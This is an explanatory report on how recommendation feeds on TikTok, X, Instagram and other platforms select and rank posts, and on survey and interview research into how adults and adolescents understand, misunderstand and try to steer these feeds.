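# Public understanding of recommendation algorithms, and how explanations affect trust and control

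## How a recommendation feed chooses what to show

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user. Examples include the For You feeds on TikTok and X, Instagram Reels, and YouTube's home page. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things, and neither can see what the software left out.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Narayanan traces three successive designs. In the first, users subscribed to people and saw whatever those people posted. Reposting then let a post travel from person to person, far beyond its author's followers. In the newest design, software predicts which posts each user will respond to, and whom the user follows matters much less. Most platforms mix the three, though TikTok comes close to pure prediction. Even when a feed holds only posts from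 followed accounts, their order matters a good deal because people stop scrolling before they reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

The large platforms run broadly similar systems. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute that likens feeds to cars describes the same three stages on every platform it covers: selecting candidates, ranking them, and assembling the feed. The companies' own accounts give more detail. X (2026) has released code for its For You feed with a description of each part, and Meta publishes shorter descriptions of its systems.

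A large platform hosts too many posts for software to study each one for each user, so the first step is a fast, rough selection. X gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere that fit the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. On Facebook Reels, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026), a lightweight model narrows the pool to between 10 and 100 reels. A video dropped at this stage cannot appear, even if the user would have enjoyed it.

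Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take particular actions on each remaining post. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, including those for liking, replying, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. Meta lists ten for Facebook Reels, including watching a reel to the end and hiding it. The software combines each post's probabilities into one score and sorts the posts by score.

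Platforms then adjust the ranking. X, for example, lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors so that one prolific account can't fill the screen. Platforms also insert ads, and their staff can intervene. Leaked TikTok documents quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute paper describe "heating", in which the company pushes chosen videos into For You feeds until they reach a certain number of views.

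As the user scrolls, the software records their behaviour and adds it to their history, which can affect the next batch of posts. Engineers also use this data later to retrain the model, so one person's scrolling slightly alters the predictions for other people.

### The score

The formula at the centre of this is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

A hypothetical platform might predict only three actions, giving finishing a video a weight of 1, liking it a weight of 5 and commenting on it a weight of 10. Suppose it has to decide which of two videos to put at the top of one user's feed.

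| | Chance of finishing | Chance of liking | Chance of commenting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.95 |
| Video B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.20 |

The user sees B first, even though they are more likely to finish A and more likely to like it. B ranks higher only because the user is more likely to comment on it, and a comment counts ten times as much as a finished view.

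With the same user, videos and predictions, the two videos would tie at 0.90 if the platform cut the weight on comments to 5, and A would lead at any lower weight. Weights can also be negative, as they are on X for blocking, muting and reporting. If the model also predicted a 2% chance that the user would tap "Not interested" on B and no chance for A, and the platform set that weight at −20, B would lose 0.40 and fall to 0.80, behind A.

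People at the company choose the weights to suit its goals. Narayanan reports that YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Facebook's main target was a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The choice depends partly on how a platform sells advertising, since a platform that sells ads by the view gains when people stay longer, while one that sells clicks and purchases gains when people interact. Weights also change often. After Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in 2023, an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted a high weight on negative feedback and that the company had already updated the file once since its release.

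The small numbers in the example are realistic. Narayanan, writing before Twitter was renamed X, put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are mostly wrong for any one person, but they are useful across very many people and posts.

### What the predictions draw on

Users give a recommendation feed two kinds of evidence about their preferences. Explicit signals are actions users take to state a preference, such as liking a post, following an account or tapping "Not interested". Implicit signals are other behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as watching to the end, replaying or skipping.

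Implicit signals are far more plentiful than explicit ones. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so it can measure how long the user is willing to watch each one, and nobody can view the feed without supplying data. Of the ten predictions that Meta lists for Facebook Reels, seven concern viewing behaviour, and the other three concern liking, hiding and asking to see less. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) lists inputs as detailed as how often a person played videos with the sound on over seven days and how much time they spent on a given author over the past 84 days.

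A second of watching may count for less than a like. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, found that liking and following did the most to personalise TikTok feeds. They also describe a *Wall Street Journal* test with over 100 automated accounts in which watch time alone strongly steered the feed. These findings can both be true because a single like may change the feed more than a single view, but views are far more common.

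A feed uses other people's records as well as the user's own. According to Narayanan, most large systems work in roughly the same way, using how similar users responded to similar posts. Users are similar if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and posts are similar if many of the same people have engaged with them. A feed can therefore show a beekeeping video to someone who has never watched one, because people with a similar history finished it.

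A feed can predict what a user will like without anyone labelling the posts. Narayanan illustrates this with a made-up table of users, videos and engagement scores, in which some videos are funny, some informative and some both. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique, can recover two underlying attributes from the scores alone and use them to predict how a user will respond to a video they have never seen, but it cannot label them "funny" and "informative". Real systems use hundreds or thousands of these unnamed attributes, and some of them track things the user never disclosed. Black users of Netflix complained that the service showed them thumbnails featuring minor Black characters, and Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Both could be right, because a system can infer something close to race from viewing history.

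If a feed showed only the kinds of videos a user had already liked, it would provide no evidence about the user's other interests. Engineers therefore balance exploitation, which is recommending what fits the interests already inferred, with exploration, which is recommending something else to see how the user responds. Vombatkere and colleagues estimated this balance on TikTok from the viewing histories of 347 users who donated their data, about 9.2 million views in total. They labelled a video as exploitation if it had a link to the user's earlier behaviour, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked, and labelled everything else exploration. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos a user saw were exploitation. Hashtags are an imprecise guide, so a video that TikTok picked because similar users had finished it could easily be mislabelled as exploration.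 The figures also describe TikTok as it was several years ago. Still, a baffling video may be in the feed to test the user's response, rather than because the system has inferred an interest in it.

### Engagement and what people would endorse

Platforms cannot observe whether a video was worth a user's time, but they can observe within seconds whether the user watched, liked or commented on it. They use these responses, called engagement, as a substitute. Engagement is a rough measure because a person may finish a video out of irritation or comment on it to object, and the viewing record looks the same as a fan's.

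Researchers describe this mismatch as a gap between stated preferences, which people give when asked, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from behaviour. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines this gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the news-rating company NewsGuard scores as unreliable. The researchers then had them build a feed for an invented person. These feeds scored higher on quality than one built to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

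The study had 20 participants, and the researchers had screened out people who showed no gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. The stated preference is also not necessarily the truer one. People may overstate their interest in serious news to a researcher, which is partly why Kim and colleagues had them choose for someone else, but people may also be more high-minded when choosing for others than for themselves. The study does support the narrower point that a click is weak evidence of approval.

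Platforms have taken some steps to narrow the gap. YouTube combines its estimate of watch time with an estimate of how much the user will value the video. Instagram predicts, among other things, how likely a user would be to tap "Interested" if the app asked. Both are still predictions, and each company decides how much weight to give them.

### Why nobody can give a short, complete reason

In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank. It multiplied the user's affinity for the poster by a weight for the type of item, then divided by the item's age. An engineer could have explained in one sentence that a photo was at the top because a close friend had posted it an hour earlier and photos carried a high weight.

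That kind of answer is no longer available. X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Instead, a neural network takes in the user's history of engagement and outputs the fifteen probabilities. An engineer can still do the arithmetic for video B and see that the 0.06 chance of a comment put it first. But the 0.06 itself can't be explained that way, because it comes from a calculation over a great many numbers that training has adjusted to fit many people's behaviour, and no single number stands for "enjoys an argument".

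A full account of that figure would explain only B's score. B's place in the feed also depends on which posts passed the first rough step, what they scored, and whether an adjustment moved any of them. The explanation "You liked similar videos" may be true of B but omit nearly all of this.

Publishing a feed's code only partly reveals how it chooses what to show. When X released its code in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that the weights appeared to be missing, as was information about the training data. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, argued that preferences written in the code of earlier versions were now contained in the trained model, where nobody can simply read them. X added a small trained model in May, but its description still gives the weights only as symbols.

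Engineers mostly learn how their systems behave from averages. They give a new version to some users, keep the old one for others and compare the results. *LIGE-GR* (2026), a paper on a new recommendation method, reports such tests on two Meta products: video views rose by 2.28% on Instagram Reels and fell by 0.52% on Facebook Video. Engineers cannot tell from these averages why a particular person saw a particular video.

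Narayanan argues that recommendation algorithms are simple to understand, and the Knight First Amendment Institute paper argues that companies exaggerate their complexity to avoid responsibility. Both claims are consistent with the description above. A feed's stages, inputs and goals can be described on one page, and platforms can comply with a law that requires them to disclose their main ranking criteria. Fully explaining a single recommendation is much harder.

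### Where language models have come in

By late 2026, platforms were using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in several parts of this process. Meta lists "how informative a post is" among its predictions for Instagram and states that a language model alone generates this signal. Snapchat has used a language model to gather candidates. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that the language model raised viewing time by 0.37% over the older model in a seven-day test, and cites similar work at YouTube. For ranking, *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker built on a language model that outperformed Netflix's existing ranker in a live test, although Netflix has no social feed.

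According to X, its ranker predicts engagement from past engagement. The ranker uses an architecture taken from Grok-1, a language model, and X calls it "Grok-based", so people may wrongly picture a chatbot reading posts and picking favourites.

Users interact with language models more directly when they adjust their feeds. Hutchinson (2026) reported in October that Facebook now lets people type what they want to see into a chatbot prompt. On Threads, a public post that begins "Dear Algo" adjusts the user's feed for three days, according to Meta (2026). Conversations with AI can also affect the feed when users haven't asked to change it. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise the posts and reels they see.

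### Knowing about a feed and controlling it

Research on how people understand recommendation feeds depends on a few distinctions. Algorithm awareness means knowing that software selects and orders what people see. Algorithm knowledge means knowing how the selection works: which data it uses, what the model predicts and what the platform rewards. Algorithm literacy combines awareness and knowledge with the ability to judge the selection and act on it. Perceived control is how much users feel they can change their feed. Effective control is how much their actions measurably change it in the way they intended.

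A user can know that an algorithm chose a video without understanding how their reaction will affect the feed. Suppose the user who saw video B first knows an algorithm recommended it, hates it, and writes an angry comment saying so. The user may think the comment has corrected the feed, but on a platform that gives comments a weight of 10, it will probably lead to more videos like B.

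## What adults know and believe about their feeds

Most adult internet users know that software selects some of what they see, but many say they do not understand how. In the UK, 85% of internet users say they are aware of algorithms that tailor content online, according to the *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In *Forced Feed* (2026), a report from the anti-bullying charity Cybersmile, 40% of UK respondents said they did not understand how algorithms work on social media. These figures are compatible because Ofcom measured awareness and Cybersmile measured understanding. Both figures are self-reported, however, and people can overrate or underrate their own understanding.

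### How researchers measure understanding

*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 academic works on how people understand algorithms. Of these, 102 explored how users themselves think about algorithms, and only 15 compared users' answers with established facts. One reason is that researchers often don't know the correct answers, because companies keep the details of ranking secret and change them often. *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2023) attributes some of the variation in how studies measure algorithmic literacy to the same secrecy.

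Most surveys use self-ratings, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret because people have different ideas of how much there is to know. Someone who claims to know "something" about algorithms may know more than someone who claims to know "a lot". Another method is to show people a list of products and services and ask which ones use algorithms. This measures awareness, as long as the list includes some that don't, to catch people who tick everything. To measure knowledge, researchers need to ask factual questions about how algorithms work.

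Gagrčin and colleagues describe a validated German scale that measures awareness and knowledge of algorithms. Its developers wrote 46 questions and tested them on 331 internet users in July 2019, then gave the best 32 to another 1,041 people that October. They had already dropped a question about whether algorithms use our dreams as data, because 97% of people got it right. The final scale has 11 questions on awareness and 11 on knowledge. On average, people answered 6.21 awareness questions and 5.14 knowledge questions correctly, with "I don't know" counted as wrong.

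The developers scored the answers with a Rasch model, which puts people and questions on the same scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's proficiency and δ is the question's difficulty. The average awareness score was 0.33. The easiest awareness question had a difficulty of −1.44, so a person with the average score had an 85% chance of answering it correctly. The hardest had a difficulty of 1.26, so the same person had a 28% chance. With this model, researchers can replace questions that become outdated as the technology quickly changes and still compare people's scores.

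Different methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same person. Imagine a woman who scrolls through TikTok every evening and has never read anything about how it works. The questions below are adapted from Cybersmile's survey and the German researchers' work.

| Method | Question | Her answer | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand algorithms on social media? | Not well | Little knowledge |
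| Recognition | Which of these use algorithms: search results, satellite navigation, printed magazines? | Search results and satellite navigation | Good awareness |
| True or false | It is always people who start or stop algorithms. | True | A misconception |
| Prediction | What will YouTube probably play after this singer's video: another of her songs or a rapper's? | Another of her songs | Good practical sense |

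A survey that relied on self-ratings would miss people who can predict what an algorithm will do but say they do not understand algorithms. Someone who has read several articles about algorithms but rarely opens a social media app might claim to understand them yet predict their behavior poorly.

The German researchers found that people who scored higher on their scale tended to do better on prediction tasks like the one in the table. But the scale covers the internet in general, so someone could get every question right and still not know how an angry comment affects their TikTok feed.

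### What the surveys have found

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* surveyed 3,413 American adult Facebook users in 2018, before TikTok became widely popular. *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (Eder and Sjøvaag, 2024) analysed face-to-face interviews with 1,090 people in Germany. Interviewers asked half about algorithms and half about artificial intelligence, so most of the figures on algorithms come from 545 people.

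| Survey | Date and country | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | May–June 2018, US | 3,413 adult Facebook users | Whether they understand why certain posts, and not others, are in their news feed | 53% do not |
| Eder and Sjøvaag | January 2022, Germany | 545 people aged 16 and over | Whether they know "a lot, something, or hardly anything" about how algorithms work | 39.9% know little or nothing |
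| Ofcom | 2024, UK | Internet users aged 16 and over | Whether they are aware of algorithms tailoring content online | 85% are |
| Cybersmile | October 2025, UK | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | How far they understand how algorithms work on social media | 40% do not |

The figures in the table come from different countries and different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. Pew asked people about one feed they used, while the German interviewers asked about algorithms in general. Ofcom's figures, which show awareness rising from 81% in 2023 to 85% in 2024, are better evidence of change.

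People can have heard of algorithms and still know little about them. In the German survey, 80.8% of those asked had heard the term, but only 29.2% thought algorithms had a strong or very strong influence on their everyday life. When interviewers gave the full sample a list of 17 areas where algorithms or AI might make decisions or recommendations, 63% recognised the selection of news as one of them. Ofcom reported in 2024 that people who get news through services such as social media generally have a limited understanding of how those services choose it.

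Cybersmile's survey suggests that self-ratings do not capture some practical knowledge. Although 40% of respondents said they did not understand algorithms, 73% were aware that they could change their feed by watching or interacting more with certain content, which is a fair description of how a feed learns from behaviour. However, 72% were also aware of clearing the cache as a method. This probably has little effect on the feed, because it deletes temporary files from the phone, while a logged-in user's viewing history is on the company's servers. Respondents may have recognised both good and bad tips they had heard before.

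Perceived control was low in both the American and the British survey. In 2018, 14% of Facebook users told Pew that ordinary users had a lot of control over their news feed, and 28% thought ordinary users had none. In 2025, 36% of Cybersmile's respondents agreed that "I feel in control of my algorithm and the content I see". The remaining 64% may include people with no opinion. Someone who doubts that they can steer their feed may understand it better than someone who thinks every like changes it, so feeling powerless is not a sign of ignorance.

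### Who knows less

Knowledge of algorithms differs most clearly by education. In the German survey, 26.8% of people with higher education said they knew a lot about algorithms, while 45.9% of those with the least education said they knew hardly anything or nothing. More educated people also do better on tests, which suggests that they aren't just more confident. Education correlated at 0.34 with knowledge scores on the German scale, and a Dutch study cited by Eder and Sjøvaag found more misconceptions about algorithms among less educated people.

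Older people also know less on average, but the gap is smaller. The correlation between age and knowledge on the German scale was −0.18. In the UK, 78% of internet users over 65 told Ofcom they were aware of algorithms, compared with about 90% of those aged 35 to 44. But older people were better than the youngest adults at recognising sponsored links. In the same Ofcom report, 59% of search engine users over 65 could do this, compared with 37% of those aged 16 to 24.

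Spending a lot of time online seems to teach people little about algorithms. Daily internet use had a correlation of 0.09 with knowledge on the German scale. Squaring the correlations suggests that knowledge shares about 12% of its variation with education, 3% with age and less than 1% with time online. Time on TikTok might matter more. Gagrčin and colleagues cite studies in which frequent use prompted people to think about algorithms, but also evidence that heavy users can remain poorly informed. Other online skills show a similar pattern. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), which draws on a survey of 7,533 UK adults, found that people aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge a fake social media profile, despite being highly active online.

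The evidence on gender is weaker. In Germany, 23.0% of men said they knew a lot about algorithms, compared with 8.9% of women. Eder and Sjøvaag measured the strength of such differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For gender, V was 0.233 when people rated their own knowledge, but 0.080 when they had to say whether algorithms or AI select news. For education, V fell less, from 0.362 to 0.252. Much of the gender gap may therefore be a difference in confidence, and Eder and Sjøvaag raise the possibility that men overrate what they know. There may still be some real difference in knowledge, since men scored slightly higher than women on the German scale.

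### How folk theories form

People who have never learned how a feed works usually still have some idea of it. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, which are informal accounts that users build from experience and hearsay. Gagrčin and colleagues describe this process as a cycle of learning in which a user notices something in the feed, wonders about it, settles on an explanation and then changes their behaviour to see what happens. During everyday scrolling, people mostly think about the algorithm when a recommendation seems wrong.

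In *Making Sense of Algorithm*, Felaco (2025) studied this process with 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26. They read short stories about other users, including a vet who mostly watches videos about animal care and notices TikTok suggesting something else. Participants said whether they had experienced or heard of anything similar and what they would advise. Felaco kept the word "algorithm" out of the stories to avoid influencing the answers. Felaco found that unexpected results on TikTok made people more aware of its algorithms and more critical of them. The participants were volunteers who answered a call on a research assistant's TikTok account, and two-thirds were students, so they may have thought about TikTok more than most people.

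People can form a theory about how their feed works from one incident. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they did not want in their feeds. One blamed a single search for five weeks of videos on the same topic. The search may well have prompted the first videos, but the person could also have kept them coming by pausing on some of them.

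People also get many of their beliefs about feeds secondhand. They compare feeds with friends, read news reports and company blogs, and watch videos by creators who claim to know how the algorithm works. Few can check this information, and it may describe another platform or an older version of the system.

### "My likes train it"

This belief is broadly correct. Vera and Ghosh cite an earlier test with automated accounts in which follows, likes and viewing had the strongest influence on TikTok feeds. The findings of Vombatkere and colleagues are consistent with this. But many users also expect a like to change the feed straight away.

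Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, using activity records donated by 100 TikTok users. They took the expectation from earlier research on what users think, so the study does not show how many of the 100 held it. An AI model converted the picture and sound of 2.65 million videos into sets of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how far apart any two videos were in content. In one example, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and each was more than 57 units from a video of a musical event.

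The researchers found that videos shown just after a like resembled the liked video less than those shown just before it. The opposite would be expected if a like changed the feed immediately. Across about 83,000 likes, the next ten videos were on average 4.60 units further from the liked video than the previous ten had been. When the researchers compared 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35. Sharing a video produced the same pattern.

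Masood and colleagues suggest two explanations. Seeing several similar videos in a row may prompt people to like one, or TikTok may start to explore other topics after a like.

This is good evidence that people shouldn't expect an obvious change after liking a video, but it does not show that likes have no effect. The study had no matching feeds without likes for comparison, and a run of similar videos might have ended even sooner without the like. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of about 5 to 11, so it may have picked some of the next ten before the user liked anything. A slower effect could have gone unnoticed because 100 videos is less than a third of what these users watched in a day. The data predate TikTok's change of ownership in the United States.

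### "My friends decide"

Nearly everyone Vera and Ghosh interviewed kept up friendships through TikTok and believed that some recommendations were based on videos they had exchanged with friends or that people in their network had watched. Newer feeds depend less on friends than older social media did. But friends often share interests, so a friend's favourite topic can appear in someone's feed even if the system doesn't use data about the friendship.

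One participant began to see car videos after getting together with a partner who liked cars, and took this as a sign that new relationships change the feed. But the participant had also visited the partner's page to look at his cars, and that alone could explain the videos.

Friends still have some influence on what people see. Vera and Ghosh cite a 2022 analysis by Chen and Shi that lists social relationships among the factors TikTok uses. The belief that friends shape the feed does more harm when it leads people to blame a friend for something the software did, as some Facebook users in the FeedVis study did when they noticed a friend's posts were missing.

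### "The app listens to me"

Ofcom (2025) reports that some adults in its long-running interview study suspect their devices of listening to conversations to target ads. The study follows only about 20 people, so it cannot show how common the suspicion is. People can easily suspect the same of a feed when it shows them a video about something they have just discussed.

Some matches will happen by chance. Masood and colleagues' participants saw an average of 332 videos a day. If each video had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something a user talked about that day, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.999³³², or about 28%. The user would then see a startling coincidence about two days a week without any listening, and would probably forget the hundreds of videos that matched nothing.

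Conversations and feeds are also linked in ways that do not require a microphone. People look up things they have talked about, and the friends they talk to may have a similar viewing history. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants kept seeing videos about antibiotics after a friend borrowed the participant's phone and searched for a health problem. If the friend had mentioned the problem but not the search, the participant might reasonably have concluded that the phone was listening.

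Meta uses people's AI chats to personalise their feeds, which makes it harder to tell when people are wrong to think their conversations affect what they see. Someone who asks Meta's chatbot about hiking boots and then sees hiking videos may be right that the chat led to the videos, although this is different from secretly recording conversations in a room.

An uncanny recommendation is poor evidence that an app has eavesdropped, because a feed would produce such recommendations anyway. This does not rule out eavesdropping.

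### "It suppresses people like me"

Gagrčin and colleagues describe studies in which TikTok users believed that the For You feed held back content connected with marginalised identities, including race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ+ identity. The belief has some basis, since a 2019 investigation by Köver and Reuter, cited by Felaco, reported that TikTok had restricted videos showing people with autism or Down's syndrome. The company was apparently trying to limit bullying, but the affected users lost part of their audience.

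A feed can also disadvantage a group when the company has no rule against that group and does not intend to harm it. According to Chen and Shi's analysis, TikTok scores a new video when it is posted, then shows it in more feeds if it proves popular. If the first viewers tend to skip videos by disabled people out of prejudice, the system may predict that others will skip them too and show those videos less often.

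An individual creator can rarely tell which of these things has happened, if any. One of Felaco's stories is about a man who makes LGBTQ+ videos, follows TikTok's rules and gets fewer views than he wants. A moderator may have restricted his videos, early viewers may have been hostile, or the videos may have interested fewer people than he hoped. He can see only the low number of views. He could learn more by comparing many similar videos by different people, but creators rarely have the data to do that.

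### Why experience rarely corrects a folk theory

Users understand a good deal about their feeds, including that feeds respond to behaviour they never intended as feedback. Nine of Vera and Ghosh's 14 participants scrolled quickly past unwanted videos so that TikTok would not register interest. Others worried that a video playing repeatedly while they were distracted would count as interest. Both ideas fit what researchers know about watch time. Users are more often wrong about how quickly a feed reacts and which of their actions caused a change.

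Users can't easily tell from their own feeds how their actions affect what they are shown. Someone who likes a cooking video never sees the feed they would have had without the like. Engineers can compare averages across large groups of people, but a user has only one account and nothing to compare it with.

Feeds change from day to day whether or not users like videos. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos in their study into 100 categories and found that people spent about half of each day's viewing time on five of them. By the next day, about four of those five had usually changed. A user who likes a cooking video on Monday will therefore probably notice something different on Tuesday and may think the like caused it. They probably also watched the video to the end, which could have had more effect. If no cooking videos appear, the user can decide that the algorithm needs more time and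 keep believing that likes change the feed.

People can notice that a feed has become worse without being able to tell why. In another part of their study, Masood and colleagues had participants use TikTok for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension removed 30% of the recommended videos at random. The 34 people who did this online rated their engagement at an average of 4.79 out of 7 for that session and 5.26 for the normal one. The researchers never told them about the missing videos, and TikTok kept supplying new ones, so nothing on the screen showed that any had been removed.

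## What adolescents understand and what they miss

Most adolescents know that software selects the posts in their feeds and that their own behaviour affects the selection. They know much less about the rest of the process, including the data that platforms gather elsewhere and how other users' behaviour affects what they see. For example, a teenager may know how to get more football videos without knowing why the first one appeared.

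The largest body of evidence is German. *Being literate, behaving literate* (2026), in New Media & Society, uses focus groups, a diary kept on participants' phones and a representative survey to examine how adolescents' algorithm literacy relates to their behaviour on social media. *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz im Alltag von Jugendlichen* (Wendt, Riesmeyer and colleagues, 2024), a report for Bavaria's media regulator, gives detailed results from what is probably the same study, since it has the same three parts. In autumn 2023, 24 teenagers took part in six group discussions in Munich, and 22 of them then kept a diary for about a week. That December, 610 people aged 14 to 17 from across Germany completed an online survey, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. The survey is the better guide to how common an idea is. The discussion groups were less typical, since 15 of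 the 24 teenagers attended a Gymnasium, the most academic type of German school.

Smaller studies cover matters the survey left out. Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues at University College Dublin worked with 87 Irish pupils aged 15 to 18 for *Teens, Algorithms, and a Seat at the Table*. De Groot, de Haan and van Dijken (2023) at Utrecht University interviewed 18 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 for *Learning in and about a filtered universe*. Alatassi, Hölig and Kessling (2025) at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg studied how 31 people aged 16 to 24 understood TikTok for *Between Appreciation and Resistance*.

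| What there is to know | How many adolescents showed it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software personalises the feed | 87% of those asked about TikTok said it often or very often showed them content because an algorithm had recommended it | Wendt and colleagues |
| Users' own actions affect the feed | 75% knew that they could influence algorithms through their internet use | Wendt and colleagues |
| Watch time counts | Many pupils mentioned it; no count | Nyhan and colleagues |
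| Platforms earn more when people stay longer | Pupils understood this clearly; no count | Nyhan and colleagues |
| Platforms collect and combine many kinds of data | Participants had limited knowledge of this; no count | Alatassi and colleagues |
| Other people's behaviour affects the feed | A few of 18 pupils mentioned it | de Groot and colleagues |

None of these studies measured how many adolescents know that platforms infer traits that users have never disclosed, such as ethnicity. The table lacks some counts partly because a pupil who says nothing about watch time in a group discussion may still know about it, so counting those who spoke would be a poor measure of how many know.

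### Knowing that the feed responds

The 87% for TikTok may overstate how many adolescents were already aware of the algorithm. Respondents first read a definition explaining that computer programs make recommendations and that their rules are called algorithms, so nobody had to come up with the idea unaided. Also, 40% said that WhatsApp often or very often showed them content because an algorithm had recommended it, although people mostly use WhatsApp to read what their contacts send them. Some respondents may have been thinking of TikTok videos that friends had forwarded, and others may assume that every app has an algorithm choosing what they see.

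Respondents also rated 13 statements about algorithms from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that algorithms recommend content to them (4.14 on average), and nearly as strongly that the recommendations depend on their online behavior (4.11). They were less sure that human prejudice can distort recommendations (3.57). Wendt and colleagues counted agreement with each statement as awareness, so anyone who tended to agree regardless of the statement would have appeared well informed.

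A true-or-false test in the same survey gives some idea of how much this matters, because three of its eight statements were false. On average, 71% of respondents recognised a true statement as true, but only 43% recognised a false one as false. The average respondent got about 4.8 answers right, slightly fewer than the five they would have got by answering "true" every time.

The teenagers weren't necessarily guessing, because they could answer "don't know" and some of the false statements were about harder subjects, such as whether algorithms are independent of state censorship. But the 75% who said they could influence algorithms probably include some who would have agreed with most statements.

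About 32% of respondents also believed that humans are never involved when algorithms are in use, and another 28% didn't know. When the researchers asked the Munich groups who makes algorithms, their guesses included nobody, an artificial intelligence and China, and six teenagers said they had no idea. Someone who thinks a feed runs itself may not realise that a company's staff choose what it prioritises and could choose differently.

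### Likes, watch time and advertising

Most of the Dutch pupils understood their feeds as simple rules about their own actions, which De Groot and colleagues summarise as "if I do this", "then X happens". One 15-year-old said that liking a single video about Israel or Palestine fills the For You page with the subject. Pupils had learned such rules by using the buttons for liking, saving, following and "not interested". They also mentioned searching, sharing and looking at something for a long time, but the buttons came first in most accounts. This makes sense, because nothing on the screen shows users that a pause counts.

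Older teenagers in the other studies often knew about implicit signals too. Many of the Irish pupils said they trained the algorithm through watch time as well as likes and clicks. In Munich, a 15-year-old who dislikes Billie Eilish swiped past her videos as fast as possible so that TikTok would stop showing them. A 16-year-old would leave a video he liked playing on repeat while he went to get a drink, hoping the algorithm would count it as 20 views. A 15-year-old girl spent a long time reading the comments under a video about the AfD, a far-right party, without liking the video, and then saw videos urging everyone to vote for the party. She suspected that the time she had spent there was the reason, and she may well have been right, although she had no way of checking.

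Other ideas in the same discussions were less sound. One boy suggested that avoiding algorithms would mean changing his SIM card, doing without his router and using a new email address every day. A 17-year-old believed she had had no algorithm on YouTube since she refused to let it remember her data. Refusing may have stopped YouTube from using her history, but software still has to choose videos for users without a history.

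The Irish pupils also understood why platforms want their attention. They explained that platforms and creators earn more from advertising when users stay longer, and that users get little of the benefit. A 17-year-old boy in Munich similarly guessed that a company's board sets rules for the algorithm and that it would make business sense to keep people in the app as long as possible. Another boy of the same age thought that the app shows people what they like to make it more fun. Both explanations can be true of the same feed, but only the business motive helps explain why it might keep showing someone videos that they watch to the end and regret.

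Pupils who knew more about the business did not feel more powerful. Many of the Irish teenagers tried to steer their feeds and still felt powerless, and one 16-year-old boy told Nyhan and colleagues that users are "just a number in their system". The Dutch pupils mostly felt in charge. One of them, a 13-year-old boy, said he wouldn't want to change the algorithm because he could already change it by liking things. The Irish pupils may have felt less powerful because they understood more, but they were also older and had just spent two hours discussing the problems of social media.

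### What happens out of sight

Adolescents accept in general terms that feeds use their data. In the German survey, they tended to agree that recommendations depend on the data they provide online (average agreement 3.92 out of 5) and that algorithms' use of personal data has consequences for their privacy (3.96). They seem to know few of the details. In *Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone* (2025), a Leibniz Institute for Media Research press release on the TikTok study, Alatassi explains that participants knew little about what personal data TikTok collects, evaluates and uses for recommendations, apart from likes, comments and similar measures of engagement. A 16-year-old boy said he had just downloaded the app and used it, without thinking about the data.

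Some of the Munich teenagers did know that information moves between services, usually from seeing adverts. One searched Google for a skateboard and then saw the same skateboard advertised on Instagram. Another noticed that when her mother looked something up on a laptop, an advert for it appeared on her mother's phone. An advert for the same skateboard makes the connection obvious, whereas a recommended skateboarding video is less clear evidence because the viewer might have seen it anyway. People may therefore learn about data sharing from adverts without realising that it can also affect the rest of their feed. Similarly, De Groot and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew that their adverts were tailored were no more aware than others that ordinary posts might be too.

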